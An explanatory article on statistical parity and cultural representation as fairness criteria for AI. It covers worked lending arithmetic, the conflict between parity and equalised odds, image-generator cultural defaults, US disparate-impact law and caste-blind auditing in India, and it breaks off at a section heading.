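# Statistical parity and cultural representation as criteria of fairness in AI

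## What statistical parity and cultural representation ask of an AI system

Statistical parity and cultural representation are two criteria that researchers, companies and critics use to judge whether an AI system is fair. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires that a favourable outcome occur at the same rate in every group. Cultural representation requires that a system include cultures and depict them in ways their members recognise as accurate and respectful. The two criteria developed in different fields and for different kinds of software, and a system can meet either one while failing the other.

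A bank might use a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, and approve or decline the application accordingly. The bank can compare approval rates between groups because the applicants are real people, they all want the same outcome, and the bank can count how often each group gets it. A group, in this literature, is a set of people who share a trait such as sex, ethnicity, religion or nationality. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan give left-handedness as an example of a trait that does not qualify. An employer who turns away left-handed applicants is being arbitrary, but handedness would deserve special concern only if it shut people out of opportunities in many areas of life, as race and gender have done.

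If a bank approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 60 of every 100 women, it satisfies statistical parity between the sexes. The calculation doesn't include whether those borrowers repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the property the model predicts, in this case the share who would repay. Base rates can differ between groups. If 90 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 75 of 100 in another, parity still requires equal approval rates, and much of the dispute over the criterion in lending is about whether that is a defect.

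Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a picture of a wedding. The couple in the picture does not exist. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Be Generated?* that classical fairness criteria assume real people, whereas an invented character has no true identity for the model to get wrong. There is also no single correct picture to check against, because many different pictures would be proper responses to the request. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, give this as the reason fairness tests built for classifiers cannot be applied directly to generative models.

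An auditor can still request a thousand images of weddings, sort the couples by apparent ethnicity, and compare the result with a target distribution, the group shares that the outputs ought to match. A company can also adjust its system to move towards such a target. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, from 2022, describes a change to how the company's image generator handles prompts that name a role or scene but not the race or gender of the people in it. The change was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

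The thousand weddings could match the world's population exactly even if every Finnish couple stood in deep snow and every Mexican couple had a mariachi band behind them. The tally would not show whether the clothes and rites were right, or which of India's many kinds of wedding had represented India.

Most users ask for a single image, which cannot reflect the proportions of a population. An image of a wedding, for example, shows one particular kind of wedding, which then serves as the ordinary one. *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) covered ten common nouns, including "wedding", and found that DALL·E 2's images often reflected the United States when the prompt named no country. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) gave the open model Flux-1 the prompt "people getting married" and got images that leaned towards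 Western settings and white couples. Flux-1 is old by now, but the pattern has continued. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial systems that rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image. They measured how much the rewritten text changed when the user added a place to the prompt, and in all three systems it changed least for the United States.

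It is less clear whether a default is wrong in itself. Most participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), an evaluation of image generators by members of the cultures concerned, found the Western default a problem. Some accepted that an ambiguous request needs a default, provided it is not always Western. Participants also suggested that a model might offer pictures from different cultural settings.

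### Allocative and representational harm

Researchers distinguish allocative harm, which a system does when it distributes jobs, loans or other goods unfairly, from representational harm, which it does when it demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) traces the distinction to 2017 work by Barocas and co-authors and by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft. Crawford's conference keynote that year, "The Trouble with Bias", brought the distinction to a wider public, and Gizmodo (2017) reported on the talk. An applicant whom the bank wrongly declines suffers an allocative harm. The wedding picture doesn't deprive anyone of such goods, but many pictures like it can affect how people see a group and how its members see themselves.

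In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) give the most careful definitions of these harms so far, though for text rather than pictures. They distinguish an output from its effect in the world. A representational harm occurs when an output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some people more power, status or opportunity than others. Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else, and makes a supposed trait a test of genuine membership. Demeaning presents a group as lower than others without setting such a test. Erasure treats a socially important difference as if it did not exist, as in the claim that bisexuality is not real. Under these definitions a flattering stereotype is still a stereotype, so showing a cheerful mariachi band at every Mexican wedding would count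 as stereotyping.

One reason to care about representational harm is that stereotypes eventually affect hiring and lending. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) accepts that representational harm often leads to allocative harm but treats it as damaging in its own right, citing the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins on stereotypes as "controlling images" that justify oppression. The harm itself is the safer reason to rely on. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 16 per cent named a representational harm together with a more distant allocative one, usually a stereotype that was supposed to distort résumé filtering. Many of those papers justified their work by the distant effect but never measured it.

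Systems that generate text and images have made this kind of harm, once peripheral, more central to the field. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, explain the shift by comparing generative systems with predictive ones. A predictive system describes a person in one narrow respect, such as creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending. A generative system produces language, images, sound or video. One chatbot can describe any group for almost any purpose, guess which groups its user belongs to, and speak as a member of a group in conversation.

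Concern about how AI systems depict people is older than chatbots. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of software that labels images, cites search engines that returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor". For years, such cases remained secondary. Engelmann and Susser say this was because most high-stakes uses of AI allocated something, and because rates are much easier to put into a formula than questions about depiction.

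The kind of harm a system can cause depends on how it is used, not simply on whether it is predictive or generative. An employer who has a chatbot rank job applicants is using a generative system to allocate opportunities. A voice-recognition system that works badly for speakers of an under-represented language withholds a useful service from them and can also lower their standing. A single product may therefore need checking for both kinds of harm.

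### Three senses of respecting a culture

People who call for AI to respect cultures often conflate three demands: that a system include a culture, depict it accurately, and adopt its values.

Inclusion concerns whether a culture appears at all, beginning with the training data. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) traced the country of origin of pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images used to train image-recognition software. Of the pictures whose origin it could identify, around 45 per cent came from the United States, 2.1 per cent from India and 1 per cent from China. *Design AI so that it's fair*, a 2018 commentary in *Nature*, reported that image-recognition programs labelled a photograph of an American bride in white "bride" and "wedding", but labelled a photograph of a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". The commentary attributes this partly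 to the imbalance in the data.

Image models do not always represent a culture when the prompt names it. South Asian participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) saw white, Western people at the centre of images even for prompts such as "Children eating street food in Varanasi". They also said that depictions of South Asia favour regional centres of power over other places and communities.

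A system can include a culture and still represent it poorly. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two models for images of people of 206 nationalities doing everyday things, so the design guaranteed inclusion. In 28.4 per cent of the 2,060 images, the people wore traditional dress, some of it impractical for the activity, including sport. The audit by Urman and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. The software that rewrites prompts added "snow" and "birch" to requests about Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics, and "pyramid" and "sphinx" to requests about Egypt. Urman and colleagues object to the use of the same few words whatever the topic, not to different results for different places, which a system ought to produce.

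Researchers need a standard to measure accuracy, and they usually choose a modest one. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) counts a depiction as culturally appropriate if its objects, practices or details are "broadly plausible" for the prompt and the setting, and uses country as a stand-in for culture. This makes the work feasible, but *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026), which describes a method for making images more faithful to a country's culture, warns that success by this measure does not guarantee an accurate picture of every community in the country. A Sikh wedding in Punjab and a Catholic one in Goa are both plausible for India, so a model that drew only one of them could still score well.

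Adopting a culture's values is different from depicting the culture accurately. Value matching means adjusting a model so that its answers fit local values, or testing whether they do. Local values are the moral and social views common in a particular country or community, usually measured by surveys. Researchers have, for example, compared models' answers with the World Values Survey, which records such views country by country. Suppose the user who wanted the wedding picture next asks whether to marry the person their parents have chosen. Even if the chatbot could draw an arranged marriage accurately and without condescension, its developer would still have to decide whether its advice should follow the majority view where the user lives. Many people want the accurate picture but not advice based on the local majority's views.

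### Where the two criteria came from

Parity has its roots in anti-discrimination law. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers debated how to tell whether a test was fair to different groups, but the debate had largely died out by the end of the 1970s. American law meanwhile came to distinguish disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating a group differently, from disparate impact, which means a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group more than another. Statistical parity is close in spirit to the idea of disparate impact. Computer scientists returned to the subject in the 2010s, and interest rose sharply in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's maker disputed the analysis. Researchers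 in this period developed a set of formal criteria, including statistical parity, that an auditor could calculate from a system's decisions.

The idea of cultural representation has more varied origins. In 1978 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman wrote of the "symbolic annihilation" of women in the mass media, meaning their absence and belittlement. Edward Said's *Orientalism*, published the same year, described how Western writers built an "Orient" out of a few fixed images. In the 1990s political philosophers such as Iris Marion Young, Charles Taylor and Nancy Fraser argued that justice involves recognition, or equal social standing, as well as a fair share of goods. Critics of Western-centred AI have since applied these ideas to software. In 2022 Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and co-authors used the term "cultural erasure" to describe technology omitting or simplifying a people's knowledge and history.

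### The main positions

Those who put parity first value it because outsiders can check it. They can compare approval rates without agreeing on what a culture is or who may speak for it, and a bank cannot easily explain the numbers away. Some would extend the approach to images. Hao and colleagues propose a score for how evenly an image generator's outputs are spread across groups when the prompt is simply "CEO".

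Others put cultural representation before statistical parity, at least for systems that produce expressive work. They think statistical measures miss most of what is at stake, and that the people depicted are better judges than an auditor working from statistics. *Back to the Communities* leans this way and argues for evaluation that leaves room for emotional responses that numbers cannot capture.

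A third camp, which broadly includes Engelmann and Susser, wants both within limits. Following Fraser, they hold that justice concerns both distribution and recognition, and that neither reduces to the other. They do not accept accuracy as the final test of a depiction, since an accurate picture of an unjust society may help keep it unjust. They would also reject a group's claim to recognition if granting it meant subordinating some of the group's members.

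Finally, some people reject both criteria and want identical treatment regardless of group. The nearest formal idea is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to a task receive similar treatment. It fits the loan example well enough, although *Relative notions of fairness* notes that people can disagree about what makes two people similar, and that a decision-maker can leave out gender and still use first names as a proxy for it. In the wedding example, identical treatment would presumably mean that nobody adjusts the prompt or the output for diversity. A defender can say that users then get what they typed, but they would also get whatever mix of weddings was in the training data.

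## Statistical parity in decisions about people

Write Ŷ = 1 when a bank's model approves a loan applicant and Ŷ = 0 when it refuses, and let A be the trait that defines the groups, with *a* and *b* as two of the groups. Statistical parity then requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The vertical bar means "given", so each side is the approval rate within one group. Most objections to parity start from the fact that the formula does not include repayment.

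### Margins, ratios and conditions

Real approval rates almost never match exactly, so anyone who uses the criterion has to choose a margin. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2012), which gave parity its standard technical definition, caps the gap between groups at a small number, ε. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap is the difference between the two approval rates. For a decision with several outcomes, such as a choice among three interest rates, an auditor adds up the gaps for every outcome and halves the total.

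US employment practice uses a ratio instead. Under federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The four-fifths threshold comes from a panel of 32 professionals that a Californian state commission assembled in 1971, and it is a rule of thumb with no deeper statistical basis. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, also describe the "p% rule", which reports the ratio without a cut-off.

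Gaps and ratios can rank the same disparities in opposite order. An employer that hires 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another has a gap of one percentage point and a ratio of 0.5. A college that admits 90 per cent and 72 per cent has a gap of 18 points but a ratio of 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A lender that approves 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another has an approval ratio of 0.92, well above the threshold, but it refuses the second group five times as often.

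Conditional parity compares only applicants who are alike in some respect that the decision-maker may legitimately consider. If L is that respect, the requirement becomes

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, L = l)

for every value *l*. The usual illustration is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, where the university admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, although more than half of the departments admitted women at the higher rate. Women had applied more often to the selective departments. A small invented case shows how this can happen. One department admits 60 per cent of its applicants and another 20 per cent, and neither distinguishes between the sexes. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the easier one, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. Conditional parity holds exactly, and the overall ratio is 0.54.

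Foulds and Pan recommend conditioning on such a factor, or using causal methods, whenever it is known. Deciding which factors are legitimate is difficult. A bank that compares only applicants with the same income will report a smaller disparity than one that compares all applicants. But if employers have underpaid one group for years, the first bank's audit excludes the effect of that injustice.

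### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose 100 people from group *a* and 100 from group *b* apply for loans of the same size, and 60 people in group *a* and 30 in group *b* would repay. A perfect predictor would approve exactly those 90 people. The ratio of group *b*'s approval rate to group *a*'s would then be 0.5, far below four-fifths.

To reach parity with the same number of loans, the bank must approve 45 people in each group. In group *a* it refuses 15 people who would have repaid. In group *b* it approves all 30 good borrowers and 15 people who will default. The true positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the bank approves, is 45/60 = 0.75 in group *a* and 30/30 = 1 in group *b*. Precision, the share of approved borrowers who repay, is 45/45 = 1 in group *a* and 30/45 = 0.67 in group *b*.

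The bank has other ways to comply. It could stop at the four-fifths ratio, approving 50 applicants in one group and 40 in the other. It could also approve 30 in each group, which satisfies parity with no bad loans. The table compares the four policies, assuming that each repaid loan earns the bank $100 and each default costs it $500.

| Policy | Approved (*a*, *b*) | Ratio | True positive rate (*a*, *b*) | Precision (*a*, *b*) | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Profit |
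|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 60, 30 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | $9,000 |
| Four-fifths ratio | 50, 40 | 0.8 | 0.83, 1 | 1, 0.75 | 10 | 10 | $3,000 |
| Parity at 45 | 45, 45 | 1 | 0.75, 1 | 1, 0.67 | 15 | 15 | $0 |
| Parity at 30 | 30, 30 | 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 30 | 0 | $6,000 |

A bank that cared only about profit but had to satisfy parity would choose the last row. Thirty good borrowers in group *a* would lose their loans, and nobody in group *b* would gain one. Defenders of parity usually have the third row in mind, so they need another rule, such as a fixed number of loans, to rule out the last.

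No real model predicts perfectly. Models produce a score, and the people near the cut-off are uncertain cases. Some of the extra people approved in group *b* would therefore repay, which makes the trade-off smaller but doesn't remove it.

### How developers enforce parity

Deleting the group label from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, seldom produces parity because proxies for the group, such as postcodes, remain. Effective methods are applied before, during or after training.

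A developer can change the data before training. In 2012 Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a simple way to do this, called reweighing. Each past applicant gets a weight based on their group and whether they repaid. The weight is the share of applicants who would have that combination if group and repayment were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. In the loan example, 45 per cent of all applicants repay and half belong to group *a*, so the expected share of repaying members of *a* is 22.5 per cent. Their actual share is 30 per cent, so each gets a weight of 0.75. Repaying members of *b* get 1.5, defaulters in *a* get 1.375 and defaulters in *b* get about 0.79. The weighted repayment rate is then 45 per cent in both groups, and a model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat group membership, or a proxy for it, as a sign of risk. The method is weak when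 the remaining variables predict repayment almost perfectly, because reweighing does not change which applicants those variables mark as good risks.

During training, the developer adds a penalty for the gap in approval rates. The model then minimises its prediction error plus λ times the gap, where λ sets how much the gap matters. Foulds and Pan choose λ by first training the model without a penalty and recording its accuracy on held-out data. They then try many values of λ and keep the one that gives the best fairness score while accuracy stays at or above, say, 95 per cent of the original. In some cases the penalised model was slightly more accurate on new data, because the penalty had reduced overfitting. A more cautious variant penalises only disparity beyond what the training data already contain, to keep the model from increasing it.

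After training, the developer can leave the model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group, approving the top 45 per cent of each. This method is the easiest to understand and the most open to legal challenge, since two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer who wants parity therefore has to build it in at an earlier stage, where the different treatment is harder to see, though it is doubtful that this makes it less wrong.

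### Why parity and equal error rates conflict

Many researchers would rather equalise a model's error rates across groups than its approval rates. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed two such criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equalised odds requires that groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In the loan example, the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves. Equality of opportunity requires only the same true positive rate.

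Everyone the bank approves is either a good borrower or a future defaulter. The approval rate in any group is therefore the sum of two parts:

selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

Now let both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, as equalised odds requires, and subtract one group's selection rate from the other's. What remains is

difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates)

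The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, the bank approves good and bad borrowers equally often. So when base rates differ, no model that can tell good borrowers from bad ones satisfies both statistical parity and equalised odds.

A model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups approves 56 per cent of group *a* (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) and 38 per cent of group *b* (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). The ratio is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for the perfect predictor. When error rates are equal between the groups, a more accurate model is further from parity.

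The conflict with equality of opportunity is less strict. If the bank approves 60 people in each group, it accepts every good borrower in both, so the TPR is 1 in both groups and parity holds as well. Only the FPR differs. It is 0 in group *a* and 30/70, or 0.43, in group *b*, where the bank makes 30 bad loans. A developer can thus have both parity and equal treatment of good borrowers if someone covers the losses from the defaults.

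People can accept the algebra and still disagree about whether parity or equal error rates is the right criterion. Someone who thinks the base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 are simply facts about who repays will take the algebra as proof that parity is a mistake. Someone who thinks discrimination produced those rates will reply that equal error rates pass the discrimination on.

### The objections of Dwork and Hardt

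Dwork and colleagues defined statistical parity to explain why they found it inadequate. One of their objections is that it can make decisions less useful. They imagine a culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the rest of society does the reverse. A firm that looks for talent among economics graduates can hire at equal rates from both populations and still pick the less talented people from the first. Hardt, Price and Srebro add that parity often cripples a predictor's utility when the outcome is correlated with group membership. This happens in the loan example, where the bank's profit falls from $9,000 to nothing.

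The loan figures support this, but they describe strict parity. At the four-fifths ratio the bank keeps a third of its profit, and with a smaller gap in base rates it would keep much more. Foulds and Pan reply that the loss of measured accuracy is intended, since a model that accurately reproduces unfair data is itself unfair. That reply works if the data are wrong or unjust, but the defaults still cost the bank just as much.

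Dwork and colleagues also describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A hostile bank could fill its 45 places in group *b* with people it expects to default, and later use the losses to justify refusing the whole group. Hardt, Price and Srebro describe a similar problem without hostile intent, in which a bank may choose carefully in one group and at random in the other because it has little data on the second. If the bank approved 45 people in group *b* at random, it should expect about 13 or 14 repayments and more than 31 defaults, and its approvals would still satisfy statistical parity exactly.

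Foulds and Pan answer the hostile version by saying, in effect, that people should not misuse parity in this way. They expect most people who adjust a model for fairness to act in good faith, and they want analysts to look at more than one number. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate misuse, but it takes too little account of the innocent version, which can occur without bad faith and is most likely for small minorities. The remedy is to report precision or the true positive rate alongside the approval rate. The objection therefore rules out parity as a bank's only test, but not as one of several.

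Parity can also hide unequal treatment inside a group. In an example that Foulds and Pan take from later work, a classifier approves only black men and white women. It approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the black applicants and half of the white applicants, but no black women. An auditor can catch this by checking combinations of race and gender, and researchers have built measures that do so automatically. Checking combinations of many traits requires a large sample, however. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, and most employers do not have enough applicants to fill them.

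In the best-known attack on demographic parity, a blog post quoted by Foulds and Pan, Hardt calls any paper that adopts it as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed". Foulds and Pan argue that parity is valid in at least some contexts. But Hardt had conceded just before his criticism that parity is "not unreasonable" for a certain set of applications, and called the case for it a subtle one to make. The two sides disagree mainly about the burden of proof, which Hardt would put on whoever adopts parity and Foulds and Pan would often put on whoever leaves a disparity alone.

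Other critics object to comparing group averages at all. In their view, a fair bank sets one risk threshold for everybody, and if a larger share of group *b* exceeds it, the averages merely reflect different distributions of risk. This position is attractive because it treats people with the same score alike, whatever their group. Foulds and Pan point out that it depends on assuming that the score measures what a person deserves and that the distributions differ for legitimate reasons.

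### When unequal base rates are unjust

The base rates in a dataset can be wrong. Foulds and Pan cite St George's, a London medical school that developed a program around 1980 to screen applicants. Its makers adjusted it until its scores correlated at more than 90 per cent with those of the human selection panel. The panel had marked down women and ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The base rate in this data was the rate at which a biased panel favoured applicants, not the rate at which they would have made good doctors. The argument for pushing towards parity is strong here and requires no view about social justice, because if the true rates are close to equal, a model nearer to parity is also nearer to the truth.

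The loan example is harder because repayment is an event, not a panel's judgment. Suppose the figures are accurate and group *b* repays less often because employers have long paid its members less. Foulds and Pan cite President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 image of a hundred-yard dash in which one runner has his legs shackled. Removing the shackles halfway through leaves him forty yards behind, so the rest of the race is hardly fair. *Relative notions of fairness* uses the term "compounding injustice" for the underlying idea that a decision-maker who treats people worse because of the effects of an earlier wrong adds to that wrong, even if the prediction is accurate. The chapter connects this with a middle view of equality of opportunity, which holds that people who now look different should be treated similarly if the difference comes from something the decision-maker ought to discount.

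Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi (2021) examine this reasoning in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. Many defenders of parity seem to hold that a decision-maker should enforce it if, and only if, the groups differ in the features used for prediction because of unjust social disparities or measurement errors. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi use two counterexamples to show that this rule isn't universally true. They therefore support parity only partially. They think the justice of the base rates matters a great deal, but cannot settle by itself whether to enforce parity.

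Even if injustice caused the whole gap between 60 and 30 in the loan example, under parity at 45 the bank still lends to 15 people in group *b* who will default, and a default can ruin a credit record or lead a family to lose its home. University teaching, by contrast, may give a student some of the preparation that an unjust school system withheld. Parity is therefore a better remedy when the good on offer helps people overcome the disadvantage that the model detected than when it exposes them to a new loss. To repair the injustice, a bank could probably do more with lower interest rates or a guarantee fund than with equal approvals at standard terms.

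It also matters which group a mistake would harm. Foulds and Pan consider cases where nobody knows whether a disparity is just. They argue that a bank that removes a just disparity harms the advantaged group, which has more resources to absorb the harm, while a bank that leaves an unjust one in place harms the disadvantaged group. If there is at least an even chance that the disparity is unjust, and correcting it loses little accuracy, they conclude that intervening does less expected harm.

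The trouble is that the bank's decisions fall on individuals. Under parity at 45, it refuses 15 people in group *a*. If it ranks applicants by financial strength, these will be the weakest of the good borrowers, who are not obviously privileged. Foulds and Pan note a similar complaint about affirmative action in the United States from working-class white people who felt they had received no such help. Their presumption is more convincing where a mistaken approval does little harm and the number of places can grow. Job interviews are a good example, as is the career-advice system from their own research, which had learned from social media to recommend computing and executive jobs to boys, and nursing and homemaking to girls. Recommending computing to more girls takes nothing from the boys, and no career recommendation is "correct" in the way that a prediction of repayment can be.

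Foulds and Pan's guidelines are narrower than their defence of parity might suggest. They advise against plain parity where the groups are known to differ for legitimate reasons, and they prefer equalised odds where the harm comes more from wrong predictions than from missing out on a benefit. They reserve strict parity for cases with strong evidence that most of the disparity is unfair. Under these guidelines, a bank with good repayment records would seldom adopt strict parity, but an employer that trains a model on its managers' past ratings often should.

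### What US law requires

American employment law comes closer to requiring parity than most law does, but even there, checking for parity is only the first step. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Court held that the requirements violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

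Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a disparate-impact case now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The 60 and 30 borrowers who would repay in the earlier example could instead be applicants who could do a job. A perfect screening tool would then fail the four-fifths test, but the employer would have an excellent defence because the tool selects exactly the people who can do the work.

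Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, an employer had to justify a test with a disparate impact by validating it, usually by showing statistically that scores correlated with job performance. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that validation is more important now that software scores résumés. She argues that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. Disparate-impact law lets an applicant challenge such a tool without proving intent to discriminate.

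The federal government has meanwhile turned against the doctrine. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability and to remove it from their regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

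The opinion mainly argues that because nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, an employer who fears a lawsuit will be tempted to adjust the numbers by race, which is itself discrimination. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The worry is fair, and the four policies in the loan table show how easily an institution can fix a ratio without helping anyone. But New Haven lost that case, and the Supreme Court held that an employer must have a strong basis in evidence for expecting disparate-impact liability before it takes such a step, so the law already penalised the overreaction. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the pressure exists even where the employer would not have been liable.

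The opinion's proposal would change the doctrine a great deal. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The opinion also presumes that common requirements are job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation, the kinds of requirement that the Court struck down in *Griggs*. It tries to reconcile this presumption with *Griggs* by pointing out that Duke Power had segregated its workforce and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, which made intentional discrimination likely. On this reading, a disparity would matter mainly as evidence of hidden intent. An applicant turned down by a machine-learned screener would then be unlikely to win, since such a tool can produce a large disparity that nobody intended, and almost any vendor can give a plausible account of how its scores relate to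 the job.

The statute is still law. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that the opinion leaves private claims and state-law claims in place. According to a headline from the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former leaders of the agency consider the opinion risky for employers, who could follow it and still lose in court.

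According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC rescinded its affirmative-action guidelines in July 2026 and planned a final rule in November to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the withdrawal has gone to the White House for review. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in the EEOC's guidelines until the end of 2026. Employers would then lose their official method of proving business necessity but would still be liable if they could not prove it. Judges may keep using the old validation standards because they have no others.

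New York City relies on publicity instead. Its Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, and divides it by the rate for the category with the highest rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 for one category would have to publish the figure but could keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

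Publicity works only if employers publish their audits, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found just 18 audit reports among 391 employers. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer can decide for itself that a human still makes the real decision, so its software falls outside the rules. Enforcement has also been light. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The federal rollback does not repeal the city's law, and National Law Review counts mandatory bias audits among the areas where states and cities are adding rules as the federal government withdraws its own.

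## Which groups are counted outside the West

Like any useful parity test, New York's bias audits need a list of groups, data on who belongs to them, and an institution able to act on the result. American auditors can largely take the list and the data for granted, because federal agencies defined the categories decades ago and large employers already record them. Much of the world lacks at least one of these three things.

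Fairness research reflects where data was available. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, classified 95 studies. Of these, 48 used Adult Census Income, a file of American census records from 1994, 37 used a set of German credit records, and 30 used the COMPAS data. Some used data from outside the West, including 18 that used records of credit-card customers in Taiwan. A researcher who develops a method on the Adult file can check it for fairness by race and sex, but not by caste, because the file has no column for caste.

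### A tool that passes by gender and religion

Caste is an inherited social rank that has long governed marriage, work and housing in South Asia. Dalits, whom the system placed below all the ranked castes and treated as "untouchable", make up about 17 per cent of India's population. Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples, make up another 8 per cent. Indian law classifies most of these communities as Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes.

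*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of what this means for fairness testing. It draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indian communities, and on news reports and policy documents about AI systems in the country. It lists seven traits on which an AI system in India might be unfair: caste, gender, religion, disability, class, ethnicity, and gender identity or sexual orientation. Interviews with experts can show what kinds of problem exist, but not how common each is.

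An invented example shows why the list matters. An Indian employer receives 400 applications, and its screening tool shortlists 160 people. Every group is half men and half women, and within each group the tool shortlists both at the same rate. For simplicity, all the applicants are Hindu or Muslim and all the Dalits are Hindu, although in reality Dalits belong to several religions.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
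|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Muslims | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Hindus | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Dalits | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Other Hindus | 200 | 100 | 50% |

An auditor who checks gender and religion finds a ratio of exactly 1 for both. Checking combinations of the two also reveals no disparity, because the rate is 40 per cent for Hindu women, Hindu men, Muslim women and Muslim men. Yet the tool shortlists Dalits at two-fifths the rate of other Hindus, half the minimum the four-fifths rule allows. An auditor using New York's categories would see even less, because American employment law classes people of Indian origin as Asian, so all 400 applicants would fall into one racial category.

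### Finding out who belongs to a group

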